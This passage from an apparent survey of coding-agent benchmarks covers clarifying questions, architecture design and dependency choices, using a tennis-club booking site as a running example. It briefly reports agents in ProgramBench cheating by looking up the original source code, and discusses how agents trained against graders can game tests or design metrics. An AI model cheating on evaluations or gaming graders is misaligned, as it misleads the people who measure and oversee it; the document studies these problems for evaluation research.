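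The restructuring also involves deleting many lines in several places far apart, and in Al-Haque and Johnson's study, tasks with such edits tended to go unsolved. An agent usually learns nothing in training from a task it never solves, so a model trained on the agent's successes would see an even larger share of small, local edits than the original tasks contain.

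## Deciding what to build when requirements are incomplete

Before an agent can limit junior members' bookings in the tennis club's program, someone has to decide what the limit is. The user and the project's developers have usually settled such questions already in an issue-fix task, but in greenfield work the agent often has to deal with them first.

### A bug report beside a product request

OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables of data, has a setting called `trimStrings` that controls whether it removes spaces from the beginning and end of imported values. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of issue OpenRefine-6609, in which OpenRefine removes these spaces from tab-separated (TSV) files even when the setting is off.

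This bug report is well posed. The program exists, so anyone can run it and see the fault. The setting implies what should happen. A test can verify a fix by importing a file with the setting off and checking that the spaces are still there.

The tennis club's request for a website where members can book courts has none of these advantages. The table lists some questions that each text leaves unanswered.

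| | OpenRefine-6609 | Court-booking website |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Should the fix also change how OpenRefine imports comma-separated (CSV) files? | Does the site handle payments and guests, or only bookings? |
| Edge cases | What happens to a value that consists only of spaces? | Does a member who cancels an hour before the game still pay? |
| Priorities | None | If time runs short, should the agent finish the phone version or the staff calendar? |
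| Data formats | None, since the file format and the program's tables already exist | In what form will the club supply its list of members? |
| Where to look for answers | The code, its tests and its documentation | The club's staff, if they have decided |

Even the bug report leaves a question about scope. The developers said that CSV imports must stay as they are. An agent could reasonably guess this, because nobody had complained about the imports. For the website, a wrong guess about payments could waste most of the work.

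### How curation removes open questions

Many real issues are much vaguer than this one. An issue is *underspecified* if it lacks information that an expert would need to write a correct solution. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's reviewers scored SWE-bench issues from 0 to 3 for underspecification, and OpenAI left out the ones that were too vague.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examined the reviewers' comments on 112 issues that scored 2 or 3. Some issues didn't make clear exactly what goes wrong, and some didn't make clear what should happen instead. One of these gaps affected 65% of the issues and the other 33%, but the paper's text and table disagree about which is which. The reviewed issues also lacked guidance on how to implement the change in 37% of cases, and steps to reproduce the problem in 12%.

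Other datasets, such as Scale-SWE, keep incomplete tasks and add the missing interface details to the problem statement.

Both methods make grading fairer, but they also settle most decisions about what to build before the agent starts. The agent still has to infer some requirements from the code, and the grader rewards a correct inference if a test covers it. The agent gets no practice at asking clarifying questions, because a standard issue-fix task has nobody to answer them.

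Curation also misses some vague tasks, as OpenAI's audits showed, and training on these may teach agents to guess instead of asking. In reinforcement learning, an agent that stops to ask a question and submits no patch scores zero, while an agent that guesses the missing detail correctly gets full reward. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes coding benchmarks for scoring a lucky guess as highly as asking to be certain.

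### Requirements that issues leave implicit

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know where agents go wrong between reading an issue and submitting a patch. Their benchmark, from August 2026, has 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. For each task, they compiled a reference list of the requirements that the issue leaves implicit and a reference plan for the change, neither of which SWE-bench has.

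The researchers decided what counts as an implicit requirement by interviewing ten experienced engineers from large companies about what developers need to know before they start. The interviews produced 57 sample questions with answers and six categories, including functional intent, interfaces and code structure. Agents running GPT-5.4 then read each issue, the repository and the developers' pull request, and wrote questions and answers about anything important that the issue didn't state. Another agent checked these against the code and the patch, and two of the researchers reviewed them all. Each task has an average of 4.5 implicit requirements.

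To write the plans, an agent divided the developers' change into steps, each with a goal, the files involved, the intended edits and the constraints to respect. A coding agent then followed each step, and an evaluator compared the result with the matching part of the developers' patch. If the two did different things, another agent revised the step. The average plan has two steps and about twelve constraints.

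Zhou and colleagues ran three agents, each with six language models, twice on every task. A judge model read the trajectories and recorded which points of the reference plan each covered. It accepted different designs that did the same job, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 50 sampled points. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Agent | Target location | Implementation approach | Constraints and validation | Resolve rate |
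|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

All three agents are better at identifying where to edit than at working out how to make the change, and worst at identifying what the change must not break and how to check it. OpenCode covers the least of the reference plans, yet it has the highest resolve rate. The judge can count only what appears in the trajectory, so an agent that makes the right edit with little explanation may score low on planning. These figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking the agents, although all three show the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

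Missed requirements were the most common cause of failure for most pairings of agent and model, accounting for between 24.5% and 46.0% of runs. The method probably inflates this share, because the judge assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent departed from the references, and requirements are the first stage. The references also draw on the pull request, which the agents never saw, so some of the "requirements" may be choices the developers could have made differently.

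### Whether agents ask

Unlike that benchmark, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) let agents ask questions. It used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 Verified issues, leaving out important details, and gave agents either the short or the full version. An agent could question another model, which played the user and had the full issue.

The instructions varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. The neutral version said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong version said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked a question in its first three turns.

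| Model | Neutral, short issue | Neutral, full issue | Strong, short issue | Strong, full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good agent would ask questions when an issue lacks detail and proceed without asking when it is complete. Only Claude Sonnet 4, when strongly encouraged to ask, came close to this. Llama asked almost regardless of whether the issue was complete. Qwen never asked, although it was about as good as Sonnet 4 at fixing ordinary SWE-bench issues.

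In a separate experiment that required it to ask questions, Qwen sometimes learned from the user which files to change but searched the repository for them anyway. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say it seemed to follow a set procedure for SWE-bench-style issues. Heavy training on issue-fixing tasks could produce such a habit, but the researchers did not study how Qwen had been trained.

Those models are now old, but Trinh and colleagues found similar problems in models from early 2026. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and human annotators put three to five gaps in each. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. For instance, one task omitted what a parser should return when it fails. The team kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

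Four models solved between 67% and 85% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the missing information. They solved between 1% and 9% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

The drop is this large partly because an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent that closed each of four gaps with a probability of 0.35, independently of the others, would close all four only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴). The share of gaps that the agents asked about is more informative. It ranged from 24% to 36%, so even the best model did not ask about nearly two thirds of them.

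### What asking gains

Every model in the *Ambig-SWE* experiments resolved significantly more of the shortened issues when it was required to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate on the full issues, and Llama reached 54%.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents ask questions in greenfield work. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on Upwork, a freelancing website, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some starter files. It can question a simulated client, which answers from the complete requirements, until the agent decides it is ready to build. The agent passes a task only if its software passes every acceptance test.

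| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request and files only | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to the agent's questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking made a large difference, but the first row probably understates what an agent can work out unaided. The tests run the software in a particular way, with fixed inputs and outputs, and the agent may have to learn some of these details from the client. An agent that builds something sensible still fails if it expects a different input format.

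The remaining gap to complete requirements suggests that the agents stopped asking questions too soon. They could ask as many as they wanted, but in a typical conversation the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the agent moved on. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of the tasks.

An agent also has to make good use of the answers to its questions. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced detailed specifications of 480 open-source projects to short requests and let agents ask up to 16 questions before and during the work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 obtained slightly more of the missing requirements but passed slightly fewer tests.

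On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues also attached every available answer to the short request, so the agent had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification, which contains the same requirements in an organized form. Turning scattered answers into a coherent product description seems to be a separate skill that issue-fix tasks rarely require.

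The timing of an agent's questions also affects how many tasks it passes. Li and colleagues compared agents that had to finish their questions before coding with agents that could keep asking while they worked. Luna passed 49% of tasks when it had to ask first and 26% when it could keep asking, while Flash passed 39% and 13%. The researchers suggest that agents that learn new facts partway through confuse their old assumptions with the current requirements.

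An agent may still need to explore before it asks. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result because their agents could inspect the starter files while they were still asking. Together, the two results favor looking first, then asking, then building. However, the timing comparison covers only two inexpensive models, and stronger ones may handle late answers better.

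### Training agents to ask

Developers can use issue-fix datasets to train models to ask clarifying questions by removing information from the issues. The original issues then supply the answers. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig did this with issues from SWE-Gym. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions, which a simulated user answered before a separate coding agent started work.

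Rewarding the question model for each issue the coding agent fixed would have required a full agent run for every set of questions. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning with a reward that averages four scores:

r = ¼ (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The first score is lower if the issue already answers some of the questions, and the second is lower if the questions resemble each other or those for other issues. Answerability is the share of questions that can be answered from the full issue, which stands in for what a real user would know. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information most closely associated with success in an earlier experiment, above all error messages and similar evidence of the failure. A set of questions that does badly on one score gets no credit for the later ones.

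They tested the result on 250 shortened Verified issues.

| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| 8B model, fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| 8B model, after reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (full issue) | 41.6% | – |

The trained model resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. The reward had to include answerability, because without it the resolve rate was 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions.

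In this setup, the coding agent never learns to notice that something is missing. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to notice missing information while working on a task. Their reward is based on the harmonic mean of the share of questions that address a real gap and the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions scores only 14.5%, so the reward discourages asking about everything. They report that the model's questions and pass rate improved, and that the gains carried over between software and database tasks. This suggests that poor judgment about when to ask comes at least partly from what training rewards.

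An agent can also filter its questions without extra training. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method in which a system generates programs for the possible answers to a question and runs them to see whether they behave differently. By this standard, it is worth asking whether late cancellations are free, because the two answers lead to different charges. The method did better than its competitors on short programming problems, but building several versions of a whole website to choose one question would take far more work.

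### Finding requirements by running a program

An agent can sometimes find out what to build by using an existing program, for example when a company wants to replace an old tool whose source code it has lost. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild command-line programs from their documentation and a copy they can run but not read.

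Documentation leaves out a great deal. The introductory page for gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates, gives a few examples but doesn't describe the tool's large library of functions. An agent that explores and writes code at the same time may also forget what it has learned. In one run, GPT-5.5 listed all of gomplate's function groups early on but never mentioned six of them again. Its program left out those six and failed 126 tests as a result.

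SpecFirst splits the work between two agents. The first only investigates the program. It tries empty and extreme inputs, provokes errors to record the exact messages, combines options that the documentation describes separately, and compares the output for similar inputs. It writes its findings in a file under six headings, such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases." The second agent gets this file, the documentation and the program, and writes the new version.

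| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, SpecFirst | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.0% | 65.1% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 2.7 |

The paper reports these gains as 6.9% to 21.3%, measured relative to the starting scores. SpecFirst also costs 48% to 130% more per program, so some of the benefit could come from the extra work. Chen and colleagues reply that the single agents always stopped by choice, well short of their limit of 1,000 turns. This shows that a higher limit wouldn't have helped, but they did not test a single agent told to go back and investigate further.

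Among 50 of SpecFirst's failed tests, 52% had a correct specification that the second agent didn't follow. In another 40%, the specification omitted the behavior, described it wrongly or was too vague. Writing down the requirements is not enough if the agent doesn't check its program against them.

Investigating a program this way resembles reproducing a bug, since in both cases the agent chooses an input, runs the program and records exactly what happens. Issue-fix tasks probably give agents more practice at this than at any other way of settling requirements.

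### When the client has not decided

Chen and colleagues say their method could work with any reference that an agent can query, including a human. But a reference program does something for every input, and the deterministic programs they studied do the same thing each time. The tennis club's committee, by contrast, may never have discussed late cancellations. Two of its members may disagree, or the whole committee may change its mind once it sees the site.

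The simulated users in these experiments are much more like the reference program. Each answers from a complete text fixed in advance. If the text doesn't cover a question, the user in *Ambig-SWE* says it doesn't have the information, and the one in HiL-Bench calls the question irrelevant. Neither can say that it hasn't thought about the matter and would like a suggestion.

Even in the jobs behind SWE-Clar, real clients were less settled about their requirements. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation, and the rest came later. When a client changed a requirement, Li and colleagues kept only the final version. They name changing requirements as a subject for future work.

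A good developer does more than collect answers from an undecided client. For the cancellation rule, they might explain what each option would mean for the club, propose free cancellation up to the day before, and keep the rule in one place so that it is easy to change. They might also show the committee a rough version early, because people often find it easier to react to a working page than to answer abstract questions. Hidden tests are poorly suited to rewarding any of this, because the club might have been happy with several rules, but a test written in advance would accept only one.

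## Designing the architecture and the interfaces

Once the tennis club has settled its rules, someone has to decide how to divide the booking program into parts. A program's *architecture* is this division and the dependencies between the parts. One part depends on another if a change in the second can force a change in the first. An *interface* is what a part offers to the rest of the program: its functions' names and signatures (what each function takes and returns), the errors they can raise, and the guarantees other code relies on.

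The booking program might have a function `reserve(member, court, start)`. It returns a booking, raises `CourtTaken` if someone else has the court, and guarantees that two bookings of the same court never overlap. Other code can call it without knowing how the program stores bookings. In an issue-fix task, someone has usually made all of these design decisions before the agent starts.

### Two programs that pass the same tests

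Suppose two agents build the club's site, and both divide it into six parts: a booking form, a bookings module, a database, a calendar page, a reminder email and a monthly invoice. Every game lasts an hour.

In program A, the calendar, the email and the invoice read the database directly. Each row holds a member, a court, a date and a starting hour. The calendar and the email add one to the starting hour to get the time the game ends, and the invoice counts the rows and multiplies the count by the hourly price.

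In program B, only the bookings module reads the database. The other parts call `bookings_between(first_day, last_day)`, which returns each booking with a start and an end. The invoice charges for the time from start to end.

Tests that book a court, open the calendar and check the invoice pass on both programs. Then the club decides to allow 90-minute games.

| Part | Change in program A | Change in program B |
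|---|---|---|
| Booking form | Ask for the length | Ask for the length |
| Bookings module | Check the whole game for clashes | Check the whole game for clashes, return the right end |
| Database | Store the length | Store the length |
| Calendar | Work out the new end | None |
| Reminder email | Work out the new end | None |
| Invoice | Charge by length | None |

An agent that forgets to update the invoice code in program A may not notice, because the code still runs but bills a 90-minute game as one hour.

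Program B is not better for every change. If the club wanted online payments instead, both programs would need about the same work. B's extra function also takes time to write. If it costs c hours at the start and saves s hours on each later change of this kind, it pays off when the number of such changes, n, is large enough that

n · s > c

When researchers test a program once and then discard it, making it easy to change has no benefit, because no one will change it later.

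### Why benchmarks supply the interface

If hidden tests call `bookings_between`, an agent that named its function `list_bookings` would fail them, however good its design. SWE-bench therefore leaves out tasks whose tests depend on names the agent isn't given, and Scale-SWE specifies the interface.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProgramBench* that most benchmarks for building whole projects also specify the interface. Commit0 erases the code inside every function and class of 54 Python libraries and has the agent fill it in. DevBench supplies requirements and design diagrams. NL2Repo-Bench describes the expected structure in prose, so the agent at least creates the files and folders. In each case the agent may write thousands of lines, but somebody else has decided which functions exist and what they are called.

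Tests can avoid relying on internal names by using the program from outside, as a user would. The agent is still given the outer interface, but it designs the inner ones. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with microservices, which are small web programs that other programs call over a network. Each of its 106 projects (30 for evaluation and 76 for training) comes with a document that lists the service's endpoints, the addresses where it receives requests, along with the data each endpoint accepts and returns. The agent writes the whole repository, and the tests send requests to the running service.

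The best system had a first-attempt pass rate of 23.67% on the Python projects and 21.45% on the Java ones. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models would probably do better. At least one system got its service to start every time, so startup was not the main obstacle. Peng and colleagues sorted 277 failures into three groups.

| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Python failures | Java failures |
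|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-file consistency | 50.2% | 109 of 174 | 30 of 103 |
| Architecture | 26.0% | 45 of 174 | 27 of 103 |
| Dependencies | 23.8% | 20 of 174 | 46 of 103 |

Cross-file consistency means the project's files agree on functions, data formats and error handling. If the bookings module returns a field called `start_time` and the invoice code reads `start`, the program breaks, even though each file looks reasonable by itself. Half of the failures therefore concern sticking to an interface, which is a more basic skill than choosing a good one.

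Cross-file failures make up a low share of the Java failures mainly because dependency problems were so common there. The share therefore understates how common cross-file failures were in Java. The evaluation set has 22 Python projects and only 8 Java ones, so if all the failures come from that set, there were about five cross-file failures per Python project and four per Java project.

The 26% for architecture is a loose estimate, since dividing a program badly can cause two files to disagree. It also includes only designs that led to a failure. Program A passes its tests, so its design would not appear in the table.

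### Rebuilding 200 programs from their behavior

ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark from the SpecFirst experiments, gives the agent more freedom. The agent's version has to behave like the original, but the agent decides everything else, including the programming language. The 200 programs, which Yang and colleagues took from open-source projects, range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files, and the largest has 2.7 million lines.

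To write the tests, an agent with access to the original source ran each program on many inputs and recorded what it printed, which exit code it returned and which files it created. The agent also measured which lines of source the tests ran and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that checked only the exit code, and the researchers threw out any test that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran a median of 86% of the source lines, compared with 64% for the developers' own tests.

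The agents worked without internet access. In earlier trials with access, judge models flagged three of the four agents for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. According to Snorkel AI (2026), a company that hosts several coding benchmarks, the ProgramBench team has since described agents cheating even with the internet blocked.

When the benchmark was released in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did not reach 95% on any program. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that a model, GPT-5.5, had solved a task for the first time. It solved the task at two effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. The SpecFirst results suggest that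 GPT-5.5 was still far from reproducing most programs.

Passing every test is a strict requirement. An agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all 770 only 46% of the time (0.999⁷⁷⁰). The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* claims that agents cannot solve the benchmark. Yang and colleagues argue that they can, because every test checks something the agent could observe by running the original program, and an audit found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. GPT-5.5's success shows that at least one program can be solved. In a program as large as FFmpeg, an agent may still have little chance of trying every combination of options that the tests cover.

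The score alone reveals little about architecture because it doesn't show whether an agent lost points by overlooking a behavior, making a coding error, or choosing a structure it couldn't manage.

### Fewer and longer files

Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the agents' source code with the original. To compare programs that did roughly the same job, they used only the runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. That left 207 of the 1,800 runs, across 88 programs.

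| Measure | Agent's program | Original program |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (median) | 1,173 | 3,068 |
| Code files (median) | 3 | 15 |
| Depth of folders (median) | 1 | 2 |
| Functions, Opus 4.7 (median) | 39 | 133 |
| Functions, GPT-5.4 (median) | 9 | 88 |
| Lines per function, Opus 4.7 | 29 | 25 |
| Lines per function, GPT-5.4 | 26 | 24 |

In 60% of these solutions, all the code was in one to three files. Yang and colleagues conclude that models tend to write monolithic programs, which keep most of the code in one place, and to use fewer, longer functions than people do.

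The evidence for this is stronger for files than for functions. Dividing the median lines by the median files gives about 390 lines per file for the agents and 205 for the developers, so the agents' files were roughly twice as long. Opus 4.7's functions were only 16% longer than the developers', and it wrote fewer functions mostly because it wrote a shorter program. The claim about long functions fits Gemini 3.1 Pro better, since its functions were 62% longer.

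The agents' programs may be shorter for reasons unrelated to design. A program that passes 75% of the tests can leave out much of what the original does. The agents also chose Python in 36% of all runs, and Python usually needs fewer lines than C or Go. The original programs in this comparison are fairly small, with a median of 3,068 lines against 8,635 for the whole benchmark, so the results don't show how an agent would organize something the size of SQLite.

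None of these measures considers which parts depend on which. Programs A and B could have the same number of files, folders and functions.

Yang and colleagues also traced how the code grew during each run. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its final code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed existing files 18 times per run on average, and its largest step typically produced 44% of the final code. An agent that writes everything at once has to choose a structure before it has run into any difficulties, and GPT-5.4 seldom revised its structure afterwards.

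### Is single-file code a mistake?

The instructions in ProgramBench require a new codebase that behaves exactly like the original. They don't require a good structure, and nobody will ever maintain the result. Splitting the program into several files also risks the mismatches between files that caused half of the failures in RepoGenesis. If the agent's only goal is to pass the tests, a single file may be the best choice.

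Two of Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the agents were not choosing so carefully. When the researchers required a different language from the original program's, each of the three GPT models improved by 4.2%, so the languages they had picked were evidently not the best for their scores. The two Opus models did worse under the same rule. The agents also stopped early. They submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, although none had fully reproduced a program, and GPT-5.4 used an average of 16 of 1,000 possible calls. A model that leaves so many calls unused is probably not choosing its file layout to maximize its score either. Habit seems a more likely explanation, at least for the GPT models.

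A simple experiment, which Yang and colleagues did not run, would help to show whether agents fail to divide code sensibly out of habit or because they can't. Researchers could ask agents to rebuild the same programs and tell them that another team will add features later. If the agents then divided the code sensibly, that would show they have the skill but don't use it without a reason.

### Comparing a design with the developers' own

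Researchers can also grade an architecture before any code exists. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents R2ABench, a set of 68 projects, 17 from graduate software engineering courses and 51 from GitHub. A model reads a structured requirements document and draws the architecture in PlantUML, a text notation for diagrams. A program then converts the diagram into a graph of components and their relations and compares it with the graph of a human-made diagram.

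A language model first matches the components, since people may give the same component different names, such as "Billing" and "Invoices." A relation is correct if it connects matching components in the right direction. The score for relations is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The club's two programs show why relations need a separate score. Suppose the reference is program B and a model draws program A.

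| Relation | In the reference (B) | In the model's diagram (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Form → bookings module | Yes | Yes |
| Bookings module → database | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar → bookings module | Yes | No |
| Email → bookings module | Yes | No |
| Invoice → bookings module | Yes | No |
| Calendar → database | No | Yes |
| Email → database | No | Yes |
| Invoice → database | No | Yes |

The model found all six components, but only two of its five relations match the five in the reference, so precision, recall and F1 for the relations are all 0.4. Both designs have the same components, and program A is hard to change because of how its components are related.

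Li and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a direct prompt and in three agent frameworks. Depending on the combination, the valid diagrams covered between 67% and 85% of the reference components. The F1 score for relations never exceeded 0.18.

Some of what looks like a serious weakness comes from the references. The researchers examined 233 of the missing relations and found that 28% could not be derived from the requirements. Scoring only the relations that followed directly from the requirements still gave an F1 of 0.11, so missing information is only part of the explanation.

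The human-made diagrams are also sparse. Those from the courses average 22.9 components and 8.8 relations. Each relation connects two components, so at least five components in an average course diagram have no connections. In a working program, nearly every part interacts with another. The models drew about 27 relations per diagram that the reference lacked. Li and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may be real dependencies that the people who drew the reference left out.

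To assess quality more directly, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate each diagram from 1 to 5 on completeness, faithfulness to the requirements, soundness of the architecture, traceability (whether each element can be linked to a requirement) and readability. GPT-5 with a direct prompt had the highest ratings on all but readability, although its F1 for relations was only 0.08. Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands had the best F1 but was rated lower than GPT-5 on everything except readability. Someone choosing between the two for design work would therefore pick GPT-5 based on the ratings and Qwen3-Coder based on F1.

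Li and colleagues take this to mean that similarity to the reference is not the same as design quality, since two quite different architectures can suit the same requirements. That is surely right in principle, but the judge's ratings are too imprecise to show which design is better. They were within one point of the human consensus for 73% of scores. This is a weak standard on a five-point scale, because a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every human score from 2 to 4.

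### Extending one's own code

SlopCodeBench tests the consequences of a design. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, or between five and six per problem on average. The agent builds a program for the first checkpoint and then has to extend its own code as the requirements grow. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives three solve rates and two measures of code quality, erosion and verbosity, where lower scores are better.

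| Model and effort | Core | Isolated | Strict | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.658 | 0.376 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 66.3% | 29.1% | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 | $1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |

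The core rate appears to count only a checkpoint's main tests, the isolated rate all of its new tests, and the strict rate those plus the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. If so, Astra at its higher setting passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints but failed at least one older test at 30 of them. The new code didn't necessarily break the old, since a mistake that an agent makes at the first checkpoint and never fixes also counts against every later one.

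Astra and Sol at the extra-high setting did about equally well on new behavior, with 62 and 63 checkpoints, but Astra's code was less than half as verbose. If cleaner code makes later work easier, Astra should have scored higher on the strict measure. It did, but only by 32 checkpoints to 28. That difference is too small to show much, and the two models differ in many other ways. Poor structure may do little harm to a strong agent's work within five or six rounds but much more in a program that grows for years.

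Astra wrote cleaner code at a higher effort setting. Its erosion fell from 0.701 at medium to 0.559 at extra-high, at almost three times the cost, although the two runs also used different versions of the Codex harness. This is some evidence that how messy the code is depends on the agent's effort as well as its ability.

### Ways to grade a design

An agent trained against a grader will learn whatever raises the score, so it is useful to ask how each grading method would score programs A and B, and how an agent could get a high score from that method with a poor design.

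| Grading method | Programs A and B | How a poor design could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of behavior | Equal | By working |
| Counts of files and functions | About equal | By splitting one file into many that all depend on each other |
| Comparison with a reference | B is better if the reference resembles B | By copying a common layout that doesn't suit the project |
| Model judge with a rubric | B is probably better | By using tidy names and persuasive comments |
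| Cost of later changes | B is better for 90-minute games, equal for online payments | By adding options only for the changes the grader is known to use |

Some benchmarks combine tests with further checks on quality. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks in 12 open-source repositories, each with six checks, and assesses whether new code follows the conventions of the existing code. Its leaderboard gives a basic solve rate and a lower "tasteful" solve rate. Claude Opus 5.5 has a basic rate of 61.8% and a tasteful rate of 39.3%, compared with 60% and 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 57.9% and 34.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. If every tasteful solution is also a basic one, more than a third of each model's working solutions fall short of the higher standard.

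The three models rank in the same order under either grading, so the stricter grading would not change anyone's choice among them. It would matter more in training, where more than a third of the attempts that now earn a reward would no longer earn one. Cognition, which makes coding agents, built the Frontier Code benchmark because it was similarly dissatisfied with tests, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional customer story. However, Senior SWE-Bench sets its tasks in existing repositories, so it mainly rewards fitting into an architecture that other people designed.

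Of these measures, the effort that later changes take is the closest to the purpose of architecture, but it is also the hardest to measure fairly. In SlopCodeBench, the same agent writes the program and extends it, so a very capable agent can make up for its own poor design by working harder. A fairer comparison would have one fixed agent make the same changes to programs designed by different agents, and record how often it succeeded and how many tokens it used. The designing agents must not know the changes in advance, and the test should include several changes, since every design makes some easy and others hard. With five changes, each attempt at designing a program would need six agent runs instead of one, which is a lot of extra compute in reinforcement learning.

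The same arrangement could grade interfaces without requiring particular function names. The second agent would get only the documentation for the first agent's functions and would have to use them to build something, such as a phone app on top of the club's bookings module. A function could be called `bookings_between` or `list_bookings`, because the second agent would find the name in the documentation. If the agent kept passing the dates in the wrong order, or never learned that `reserve` can raise `CourtTaken`, that would count against the interface.

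## Choosing dependencies and setting up the build

Most programs rely on *libraries*, code that other people published for reuse. The libraries a program needs are its *dependencies*. Developers list them in a file called a manifest, and a package manager downloads them from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An agent that builds a program from scratch has to decide which libraries to use, if any, and get them to work together.

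### Three decisions behind an invoice

Suppose the tennis club wants its monthly invoices as PDF files. The agent first has to decide whether to write the PDF code itself or use a library.

If the agent wants to use a library, it has to decide which one. Library P does everything the club needs, but nobody has updated it for four years. Library Q gets regular updates, but its license has conditions the club can't accept.

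Finally, the agent has to find versions that install and run together. Suppose Q needs version 10 or later of an image library, but the program's chart library needs a version below 10. The package manager won't install Q and the chart library together until the agent finds a different version of one of them.

A test could create an invoice for two games and check the total.

| What the agent did | Result of the test |
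|---|---|
| Wrote 600 lines of PDF code | Passes |
| Used P, which nobody maintains | Passes |
| Used Q, despite its license | Passes |
| Used Q with versions that conflict | Fails, because the program doesn't install |

The test can check only the third decision. The first two also have better and worse answers, but these depend on things outside the program, such as who will maintain the 600 lines and who will fix a security hole in P. A bad choice of library would fail the test only if the library couldn't do the job.

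### Why issue-fix tasks leave none of them open

An issue-fix task settles all three decisions in advance, because the dependencies and the build system already exist, as Yang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Zero2Repo* (2026). The grading can also penalize adding a library. SWE-bench's grader installs the project before it applies the agent's patch, so a library that the patch adds will be missing when the tests run, unless the environment already contains it. Without network access, the agent can't download a new library to try it.

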